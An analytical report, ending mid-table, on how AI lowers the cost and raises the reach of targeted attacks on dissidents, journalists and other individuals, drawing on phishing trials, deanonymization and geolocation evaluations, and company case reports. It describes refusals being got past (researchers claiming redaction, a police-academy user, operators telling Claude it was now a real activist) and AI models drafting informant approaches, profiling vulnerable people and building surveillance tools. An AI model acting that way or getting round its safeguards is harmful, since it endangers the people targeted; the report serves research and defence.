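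The researchers tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real passwords. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were real. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the language model cost $60 to $100, so using the model would pay off only if each extra password brought in more than about $0.40.

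In a second experiment, the researchers looked for blackmail material. They sorted the emails into 150 sets, one for each employee, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone that employee emailed. The model correctly identified one trader's wife, partly because the couple discussed groceries. It also concluded from flirtatious messages and secret meetings that he was having an affair with a colleague, without needing any single email to state it. The instruction contained nothing hostile, and a biographer might give the same one.

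This search would have cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection, and no cheaper model could do it reliably. That is a poor investment for a criminal with 150 random inboxes, since most of them may contain nothing worth paying to hide. But the cost per person is perhaps $20 to $50, which someone who already wanted to ruin one particular employee could have afforded in 2025.

Other tests bear on campaigns against exiles and former partners:

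- **Languages.** The researchers translated 1,000 of the documents into other languages. The conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total, while the language model's results varied by about 6%. They didn't test Uyghur or Tibetan.
- **Photographs.** From 540 pictures on one researcher's phone, the models worked out relatives' identities, addresses and dates of birth, and found medical information on a scanned invoice.
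- **Accounts.** Given the login cookies for a test Facebook account, a model read private conversations, looked at pictures and sent a message.

Refusals were a minor obstacle. The researchers wanted Social Security numbers from scanned files about the Kennedy assassination, so they told the model they were going to redact the numbers. It still refused 1,067 images, but the release had 83,741 pages.

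Much of this was too expensive for ordinary criminals. Searching a million random web images at about a cent each turned up 12 with sensitive financial information, or more than $800 per image found. Checking 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws cost $270 and found three serious ones, in software with too few users to justify the effort. Carlini and colleagues concluded that none of their attacks was likely to be profitable yet, but that falling prices would soon change this.

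They left states out, reasoning that governments attempting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need. That is less convincing for the campaigns against Uyghur and Tibetan activists, where hurried contractors mixed up their own invented names, because operators like that could use help from AI.

### Whether costs have fallen since

The general fall in AI prices supports the prediction. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about threefold a year on one mathematics test and as much as a thousandfold a year for some levels of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, an Enron search that cost $3,000 in May 2025 would cost about $500 by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, because that rate was measured on a mathematics test rather than on searching email.

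More direct evidence on the cost of investigating a person comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind online profiles. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and gave an agent a description based on each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

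People who publish their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people behind most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. In a more realistic test, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. It seems to have identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. They name stalking as one of the threats and note that the task gets easier when there are fewer candidates and the right person is more likely to be among them. A government trying to find out which of 200 known exiles writes an anonymous column would have both advantages.

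Extortion has become cheaper too, at least in the laboratory. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs the whole attack and writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's files. One run cost about $0.70, and smaller open-weight models could eliminate the model fees. At that price, criminals could profit from victims who were once too poor to be worth targeting. Carlini wrote in November 2025 that recent malware had begun to tailor blackmail to its victims, which suggests the change had moved beyond prototypes within months.

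### Whether targeting becomes mass abuse

If tailoring costs almost nothing, we might expect criminals to tailor every attack. In Herley's formula, a cheaper attack lowers T, the success rate the attacker needs. Once T falls to one in 10,000, the same as the share of viable victims (d), T/d is 1 and the attacker can profit from sending tailored attacks to everyone, without having to choose victims.

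Judging by prices, AI seems to have made targeting worthwhile for some crimes but not for others. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a phishing email from someone's public social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004. The hour of minimum-wage labour in Herley's comparison costs roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as much. If one email in 10,000 succeeded, the writing would cost at most $40 per victim, which an extortionist or a bank thief could easily recover. But each email still costs 100 to 200 times the $0.00002 that personalisation was worth to the spammers. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a retail price of $60 for sending a million plain messages. Generating a million tailored ones would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before sending, so sellers of cheap goods have little reason to switch.

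*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compares the available figures and finds that they can't establish whether phishing is becoming more or less targeted, partly because some are counts of complaints to the FBI and others are counts of confirmed incidents. People still fall for crude messages, and criminals who succeed with them may not bother to write better ones.

Even if tailored crime becomes common, it will differ from a campaign against twelve journalists. A criminal who sends a million personalised emails doesn't care which recipients fall for them. The operation still needs many requests or its own hardware, many mailboxes to send from and some way to collect the money, and investigators can look for all of these. The operator targeting the journalists can use the same technology to approach them again with better pretexts, without making more requests than before. A safeguard that is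 good at catching bulk personalisation could still miss this operator.

Cheaper labour could also widen a campaign without turning it into mass abuse. An operator with limited hours who targeted a newspaper would have left alone its freelancers, its sources and the relatives of its staff. The operator may now be able to research several hundred of these people. Carlini and colleagues expect that many more people will need the precautions that once made sense mainly for officials, the wealthy and political dissidents. People close to dissidents are likely to be among the first to need them.

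### What still limits an attacker

In nearly all of their experiments on personal data, Carlini and colleagues already had the data. The Enron emails are public, and the phone belonged to one of the researchers. A model can't search the editor's inbox until someone gets into it, which is why the attackers in the Citizen Lab's investigations spent months asking for passwords. AI is also making break-ins easier. In May 2025, the researchers thought language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. Six months later, Carlini reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 30 tries, could find the known flaws in 66% of the programs in a test where the best model had originally managed about 13%. A former partner who set up the victim's phone or shared a password may not need to break in.

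Trust is harder to automate than writing. A model might have given the fake journalist who approached Kuochun Hung better questions, but it couldn't have made the two of them long-time acquaintances or provided a colleague willing to vouch for the journalist. An attacker can exploit some of that trust by taking over a colleague's account, although *Engineered Persuasion* cites research showing that how much AI helps in such attacks depends on the organisation.

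The attacker also has to act on what the AI finds. Herley notes that bank thieves depend on "money mules", people who pass on stolen funds, and that each is useful only once or twice before the bank starts reversing the payments. More stolen passwords don't help a thief who has run out of mules. A government may face a similar shortage of officers to question relatives, though it can choose whom to visit first. A stalker who learns the victim's new address can go there without anyone's help.

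## Experiments on how much AI helps an attacker against one person

Easier writing and research help an attacker only if the results work on real people. Experiments can test this by comparing what an attacker achieves with and without AI. Anthropic calls the difference uplift.

In a targeted campaign, uplift can mean getting the same result with less time or money, as when the operator pursuing the exile newspaper gets a summary of a reporter's articles in a minute instead of an afternoon. It can also mean a better result, such as an email that more people believe, or a new ability, such as chatting with a source in a dialect the operator doesn't speak. Evidence for one kind of uplift isn't evidence for the others, and researchers have mostly measured the first two.

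### Single emails

In 2024, a team based largely at Harvard recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and email lists at universities, for what it described as a study of targeted marketing emails. The results appeared that December in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) and later in a journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25. In the group that received lightly edited spam, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people could correct the tool's work.

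The apparent tie between AI and the experts doesn't compare them on the same task. The experts described a research project broad enough to suit people in many fields, while the AI tailored each email to one person's work and contacts. A formatting error also altered the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked. By subtraction, only about five of the other 13 did (38%). The groups were also so small that the true click rate for the AI's emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

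The time saved is clearer. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, taking about 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting the AI's work took a few minutes, and the AI working alone cost about four cents per email. The AI found accurate and sufficient information on 88% of participants, though they had already told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find.

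*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails sent to roughly 9,000 employees of a public university. The AI-written emails could work as well as the human-written ones, but they were templates that weren't tailored to individual recipients.

The largest test of tailored emails is less favourable to AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Their AI system started with only a work email address, searched for public information about the person and used it to write a tailored email. About 10% of people clicked on these emails, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether written by a person or an AI. But when an experienced phishing researcher wrote the tailored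 emails, 24% clicked. The researcher spent only seven minutes on each person, including five on research. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so the 24% figure is imprecise, but the true rate is probably at least 17%.

In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 among staff with public information online. Smaller groups of these staff received generic emails, and roughly 5% clicked on the human-written version and 7% on the AI-written one. The researchers emphasise that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate, but this overstates the effect because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who tended to click less.

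The AI's emails worked least well on the people it had found the most about. About 6% of them clicked, compared with about 12% of everyone else who received a tailored email. When the models had more material, they paraphrased it, dropped concrete details and strayed from the person's work. This may be a weakness of the small open-weight models in the trial, since ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal comparison. The result may therefore offer little reassurance to journalists, who can hardly avoid having a public profile.

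An operator with twelve targets would have had little reason to use this system. Writing to all twelve by hand would take 84 minutes, at seven minutes each. The AI would have saved most of that time but gotten fewer than half as many clicks, and someone with six months to spend has little need to save an hour or so. The system was useful for reaching thousands of people, too many to write to by hand. Heiding and colleagues similarly estimate that an attacker who built a tool like theirs would have to target at least 2,800 people to break even. They make an exception for single, disruptive attacks like the 2016 email to John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, because money is a poor measure of what those attacks achieve.

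### What personal details add

*Engineered Persuasion* tested whether giving an AI more details about people makes them more likely to click on its emails. The researchers showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written using details about them, and asked what they would do. When the model had only their place of work, the workers said they would click in 31.9% of cases. When it also had their name, job, duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project, the figure rose to 43.0%.

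Details helped when they were accurate, but one participant became suspicious of an email that mentioned lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Others noticed that a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams. The participants in this study supplied the details themselves, which may explain why extra information helped here and not at the German university. A former partner could supply similar details from memory.

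When participants said they wouldn't click, tailoring also made them less likely to say they would report the email. That share fell from 37% with the least information to 28% with the most, and more said they would delete it. If real targets do the same, a well-researched email is less likely to reach an investigator even when it fails. But this is a weak test of behaviour, because the participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it measures the value of information to an attacker who already uses AI.

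*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a separate trial that sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. The trial shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people, but it didn't compare them with human-written ones. The emails were also fairly generic, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event, and unlike what an attacker would send to someone they had studied for months.

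### A week of conversation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, comes closer than trials of single emails to testing whether an AI can keep up a correspondence under a false identity. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, without being told that one was an AI. The AI partner used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that helped it remember earlier conversations and reply at a human pace. The other partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI than in the human partners.

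This is some of the best evidence that AI can make an attack more effective as well as cheaper, and it concerns the slow trust-building that targeted campaigns depend on. But the percentages represent ten people and four people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university employees, whereas a professional scammer may have months of practice. The participants had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while a suspicious reporter can stop answering.

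The researchers also interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations between late 2024 and 2025, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Its uses included writing to scam victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and other languages. This is evidence that AI gave a new ability to workers who didn't speak those languages. Anthropic's case of an operator approaching possible informants in Syria in an unfamiliar Arabic dialect is similar evidence. But interviews and case reports can't show how convincing the messages were to native speakers. None of the trials measured whether AI lets an attacker deceive someone in a language the attacker doesn't know, although this may be the most valuable help AI offers in a campaign against exiles.

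The interviews also suggest a limit to AI's role. Managers still used people for most of the conversation because forced labour cost less than AI, and they left senior staff to handle the final stage, in which the victim hands over money.

### Putting names to accounts

Lermen and colleagues, whose AI agent identified two-thirds of a group of Hacker News users, also tested the reverse search, starting with a known person and looking for that person's pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. They tried to find the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, after removing names and links. When they set the system to be cautious enough that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the people. An older statistical method, adapted from one that had identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%.

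The gap is so large partly because the older method needs structured data, such as ratings, and can do little with ordinary prose, which a human investigator can read. Lermen and colleagues argue that their system uses the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the lower cost. That seems right, but they didn't give the same accounts to human investigators, so the experiment can't show whether AI is also more accurate than a person.

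The study does show that people's comments are easier to link when they reveal more. In another test, the researchers tried to match people's comments in Reddit's largest film forum with the same people's comments in smaller film forums. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An exile who has written under one pseudonym for years is probably much easier to identify than someone who posts occasionally.

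Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports an evaluation closer to political surveillance. The company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and built 200 tasks from them. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into those an intelligence agency would want to target, those close to such a target, and those of no interest.

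Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good as the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium tasks, but did worse when the fictional protesters had covered their tracks more carefully. Careful habits still offered some protection, at least against that model. A government could use Kimi K3 for this without any AI company noticing.

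No people did the same tasks for comparison, so the clearest gain is again in time. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well a model would do against a real movement.

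### Finding where someone is

The same evaluation tested whether models could tell where someone had taken a photograph. The team used 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with the location data hidden, and didn't let the models search the web. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the right place, and 24% were within 1 km.

For a human comparison, Anthropic used published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street scene is. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could move around the scene, which gave them more information than a single photograph. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that AI gives better results than almost anyone an attacker could hire, and a stalker without AI would be unlikely to find anyone with that skill.

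An error of 37 km may reveal which city a person has fled to but not which street they live on. Guesses within 1 km are more worrying for someone in hiding, and even a weaker model, Kimi K3, placed about 17% of the photographs that closely despite a median error of 385 km. An attacker with several pictures of the same neighbourhood needs only one to contain a good clue, but must also recognise which guess is right.

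In another test, Anthropic gave models a week of tweets from each of 1,697 people, collected in 2010, and asked where each person lived. This time the models could search the web. The best models had a median error of about 20 km, and Kimi K3's was 26 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 people, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a street or a university hall. Another 17 had revealed their location through slang, local sports teams, bus or train lines and similar clues. Anthropic attributed most of the remaining 23 to luck.

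The models often tried to locate users by first identifying them. After one user posted a tribute to a grandmother that included her surname, two models searched for family records. The records led them to the correct metropolitan area for the family, but the user lived about 90 km away. Anthropic had restricted the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, and it expects models without those restrictions to do better.

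Anthropic didn't measure uplift directly in any of these tests. The text test had no human comparison, and a patient person could surely have found the 95 people who named their street or hall, so the gain for them is again lower cost. The models also started from almost nothing, so the tests don't show how much easier the search would be for a former partner.

### From volunteers to wary targets

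The phishing trials count a click as a success, even if the attacker never gets into the target's account. Mehmet Tohti clicked on an attacker's link but never gave up his password, and these trials would have counted the attack as a success.

On the other hand, an attacker with twelve targets may need only one of them to make a mistake. Suppose that each person's decision is independent and that, as with the AI's emails at the German university, each has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of the twelve clicks is

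1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If each generic email has a 4% chance of getting a click, the chance that at least one person clicks is about 39%. After three rounds, it rises to 77%, compared with 98% for the better emails. Repeated attempts therefore make up for much of the difference between a good email and a poor one, so a difference in click rates doesn't translate directly into a difference between campaigns. The calculation overstates the risk to a newsroom whose staff warn each other after the first attempt, and a single click may achieve nothing.

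The participants differed from dissidents and reporters in ways that could push the results in either direction. Students and university staff may be less wary because they have little reason to expect phishing emails from a government. But reporters have to open messages from strangers, since some are sources. The German university had warned its staff about phishing a week before the emails began, which probably lowered the click rate. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks.

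More realistic trials would be hard to justify. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* had people rate how suspicious emails looked, because measuring how well the emails worked on targeted individuals would have raised serious ethical concerns. Researchers could not responsibly deceive an exiled journalist for six months, so evidence about long campaigns has to come mainly from real cases.

The age of the models also matters. The trials at Harvard and the German university, the workplace survey and the WhatsApp study all used models from 2024 or early 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. Models were already improving quickly then. Heiding and colleagues judged that 25% of the emails from their 2023 study needed no changes, compared with 71% of those from 2024. There is no obvious reason why a better model couldn't exceed what one researcher can do in seven minutes, although Czybik and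 colleagues treat their handwritten emails as an upper limit. The late-2026 models might well have beaten that researcher, but none of these trials tested them.

### Whether capable attackers needed the help

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that AI has changed much for the people most at risk. Attackers were writing convincing emails to Tibetan groups more than a decade ago, and Chinese contractors sell this work cheaply. The German trial supports this doubt, since a competent person with a few minutes did better than the AI. So does OpenAI's judgement that the phishing operators it banned had gained speed and fluency but no new technical capabilities. If a government already has enough skilled staff, AI may mostly save them time.

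In the WhatsApp study and the photograph test, by contrast, the AI seems to have done better than the people it was compared with. Anthropic also argues, from cases on its own platform, that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals. It describes several criminals, a state espionage operator and a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI services. Each kept up attacks on multiple victims that, according to Anthropic, would have required many skilled people a year earlier. But these were mostly break-ins to computer systems, Anthropic had to estimate what the attackers could have done without AI, and it selected the cases because they were notable.

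In the phishing trials, AI took much less time than trained people but did not clearly get better results. An untrained attacker, such as a former partner, might gain much more from using AI.

The phishing trials can't measure how much AI helps an untrained attacker, because experts set up the AI in all of them. Heiding and colleagues estimate they spent about 260 hours building their tool, and the German team trained one of its models specially for the task. A better test would recruit ordinary people, give half of them a standard AI subscription, and ask everyone to research a consenting stranger and win that person's trust. It would also show how often the AI refuses to help.

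## Campaigns that AI companies have reported

The case reports that AI companies publish after banning accounts cover hostile operators and the people they pursue, who rarely take part in experiments. But the reports can't show what the operators would have achieved without AI.

The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts. The companies are also describing misuse of their own products and their own success in stopping that misuse. Much of what they know about the targets comes from the operators, who may exaggerate to please their superiors. The reports are therefore better evidence of what AI did than of what happened to the targets.

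### Harassment described in status reports

One of the most detailed cases involves the ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. This user had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert efforts to influence or silence the government's critics in China and abroad. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for traces of what the user described.

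One tactic was to falsely announce a dissident's death. The user wrote that operators had made a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian and posted them in bulk. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such material had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August 2023, but couldn't establish who ran it.

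The operators used X's own rules against another dissident, Hui Bo. According to the user, they posted abusive replies to Hui's posts until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his responses. They hoped to trigger X's automated enforcement, which might act on the complaints without detecting the provocation. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts resembling Hui's, so that people searching for him would find a fake.

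On 29 November 2025, OpenAI saw that X had indeed restricted Hui's account, which had about 11,000 followers, and that searches for his name returned impostor accounts. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, so the restriction may have had another cause. On Bluesky, a rival of X, it found five accounts in Hui's name, all created on the same day in December 2024. The user had explained that operators were creating such accounts before the real dissidents could move there.

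Operators also attacked dissidents' reputations. Wang Dan had faced accusations of sexual abuse, and the user wrote that operators had invented claims tying two other dissidents to the scandal. OpenAI found such stories on Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and other sites, dating from about mid-2023. They always used the same three names, and often homophobic and pornographic language.

Some of the closest matches were in unusual wording. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal information about more than 20 dissidents to pressure them. The same phrase is the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. The user also listed a rare hashtag from the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI found the hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025, around the time the user reported its launch.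 An outsider is unlikely to have known it that early.

Some of the most serious claims were about actions that would have left no trace online. The user wrote that operators posing as US immigration officials had warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that the dissident's public statements broke the law. In another case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures as if the posters were genuine. OpenAI had no way to check either story.

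Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, called this kind of repression "industrialized", according to Taiwan News, but ChatGPT's known contribution was mostly clerical. None of the public posts that OpenAI matched to the user's claims appeared to come from its models, and the hoax about Jie's death took place more than two years before OpenAI published the case. Other AI models may have contributed more. The user wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two language models from China, and with an image-recognition model. The user also suggested that operators had attached AI-generated screenshots to some false complaints.

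### Repeated work against Li Ying

Li Ying runs the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which collects protest footage and censored news from China. The user in the status-report case described attacks on him and on the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. OpenAI found an X account that had posted nine replies in January 2025 to a post in which Li quoted a study by the group. Some were insults, and others accused Li and the group of spying for foreign countries. The account then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published six messages against Takaichi, five of them with the campaign's hashtag. Its operator had apparently kept it in reserve between attacks on a dissident and on a foreign head of government.

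OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes other operators who targeted Li. They probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked for insults about Li and also tried to harass the commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and the owner of the X account @SydneyDaddy1.

A subtler request concerned a former Chinese police officer living in the United States. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants and had ChatGPT draft messages to a YouTuber, encouraging the former officer to speak about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. A reader who saw only one of the messages would find no insult or threat in it. The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, such as code to automate logins, lists of usernames and reports on their activities.

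Most of the posts OpenAI found in these cases drew little or no response. OpenAI is not a neutral source, because the operators mainly attacked American data centres and technology policy, and OpenAI believes a related network spread false claims about ChatGPT's security.

Li was also on the watch list of a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that Anthropic found among its users. The unit used Claude Code, a programming tool, to collect social media posts, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports. In three separate cases within about a year, users of two AI companies' products targeted Li.

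### Approaches under false identities

The operator who used Claude to approach people in Syria was seeking informants among those who might have access to Uyghur armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China designates as terrorists. The operator used other tools to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then had Claude turn them into structured records in Chinese. According to Anthropic, the records identified people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and showed who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China.

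Claude scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic. Over several days of conversations, it translated the replies and advised the operator. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude also played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the dialect, the military terms and the psychology of the messages. The operator offered money for information about the units. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform.

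The same operator planned to target journalists, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*, with mass complaints to platforms, similar to those against Hui Bo. The plan also called for portraying the journalists as fronts for foreign interests and using bots to spread the attacks. Anthropic describes the plan but doesn't report that anyone carried it out.

Anthropic also banned a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The network posed as a real activist whom its targets already knew. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operators obtained his posts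 and contacts, or whether he knew about the impersonation.

The network then analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. It built further profiles from over 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. The operators oppose the Iranian government, but the profiles could endanger the people they describe if the government obtained them.

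In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", the operators of a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, invented a Hong Kong company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. They drafted emails in English offering paid consulting work to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. They praised the recipient's public-sector experience, promised confidential and undemanding work, and tried to move the conversation to a video call. One operator uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and had ChatGPT tailor the email to it. Another asked how to install face-swapping software and use it live.

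An ordinary recruiter might have made several of these requests. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the operators had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

Google has seen similar preparation by users of its Gemini models. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. Another group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Google soon saw that group send phishing emails to all the accounts it had looked up, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is one of the few published cases in which a company could connect research done with an AI service to an attack on the same people.

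### Files on chosen people

Governments also used AI to compile files on people they might later pressure. Anthropic banned a group of accounts that it links to a Chinese intelligence operation on religious affairs. One operator simultaneously produced dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong. The targets also included private citizens, one of them an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

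The operator collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts. Each dossier followed a template with sections for the person's activities related to China, scandals, and *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", meaning anything the state could use as leverage. Claude translated, summarised and formatted the material. The operator also gathered floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used a dossier to threaten its subject, so the harm in this case is potential.

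Three related cases concerned "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One involved the cyber police unit that watched Li Ying. In another, a user at a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report. Claude refused at first, but the user then got it to name ten private citizens for "control". The categories of control included intercepting people on their way to file complaints with the authorities, summoning people for coercive talks, and closely monitoring people's movements and communications. Anthropic calls this user a student in one passage and an academic in another, and doesn't report whether police acted on the list. A student could conceivably have written the list as an exercise, though the people on it were real.

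The third user worked for a local state security bureau and had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also asked about the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and of film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic treats these requests as scouting before an operation, but people who wanted to attend would ask the same things. The user later wrote a manual of the workflow for colleagues, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an analyst for China's national security apparatus.

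Powerful people can be targets too. Anthropic linked one account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and dossiers on UN human rights experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic states in its overview that someone delivered such testimony in a live session, but in its description of the case it says it couldn't confirm that the testimony or the dossiers had reached their intended audiences.

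Google has described similar cases in less detail. It found that a China-based group it calls Temp.HEX had compiled information on specific individuals, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no attack result directly from this research, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes someone who tried to learn the exact make and model of an important target's computer by asking a language model to find photographs of the target using it.

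### Software for watching people

In other cases, the operators mainly wanted software. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit used Claude to build an interface for Arman, which is probably a government system for managing surveillance cases. A person's file in Arman contained their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, as well as a tab marked "action". The unit also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

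The other unit, in Qom, used Claude to do its software engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected users' identities from social networks. The unit also built a program to unmask users of a messaging service, another to match phone numbers to names, and a phishing page for national identity numbers. Its bot for filing mass complaints on Telegram automated the kind of attack that operators in China had described using against Hui Bo. Anthropic reports that a member of the unit used the extension to collect identities in bulk, but does not say how many victims there were.

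The largest system was the Malian surveillance platform, Lakana 360. Its builder was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The platform captures call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three national mobile operators. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and track people on a watch list by area. Officers can also request a dossier on any phone number without a warrant, because the consultant removed that requirement.

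Most of the 25 million SIM cards the platform covers belong to people nobody has singled out. It becomes a tool for targeted campaigns when an officer enters a journalist's number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society. Anthropic doesn't report whose numbers officers have looked up. AI models on the platform's own computers produce the dossiers, so the service could keep using the platform after Anthropic banned the consultant.

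Private companies sell similar products. Anthropic banned another account whose user was building a platform to map social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, including members of the diaspora, and classify them as supporters or opponents of their government. Anthropic linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had approached or hacked the people it classified.

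### Volume, victims and AI's role

The table compares the main cases. The companies rarely publish how many requests an account made, so most entries for platform volume are estimates based on the number of accounts, the material those accounts processed and how often they produced reports. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for the groups it tracks.

| Case | Platform volume | Number of victims | AI's role |
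|---|---|---|---|
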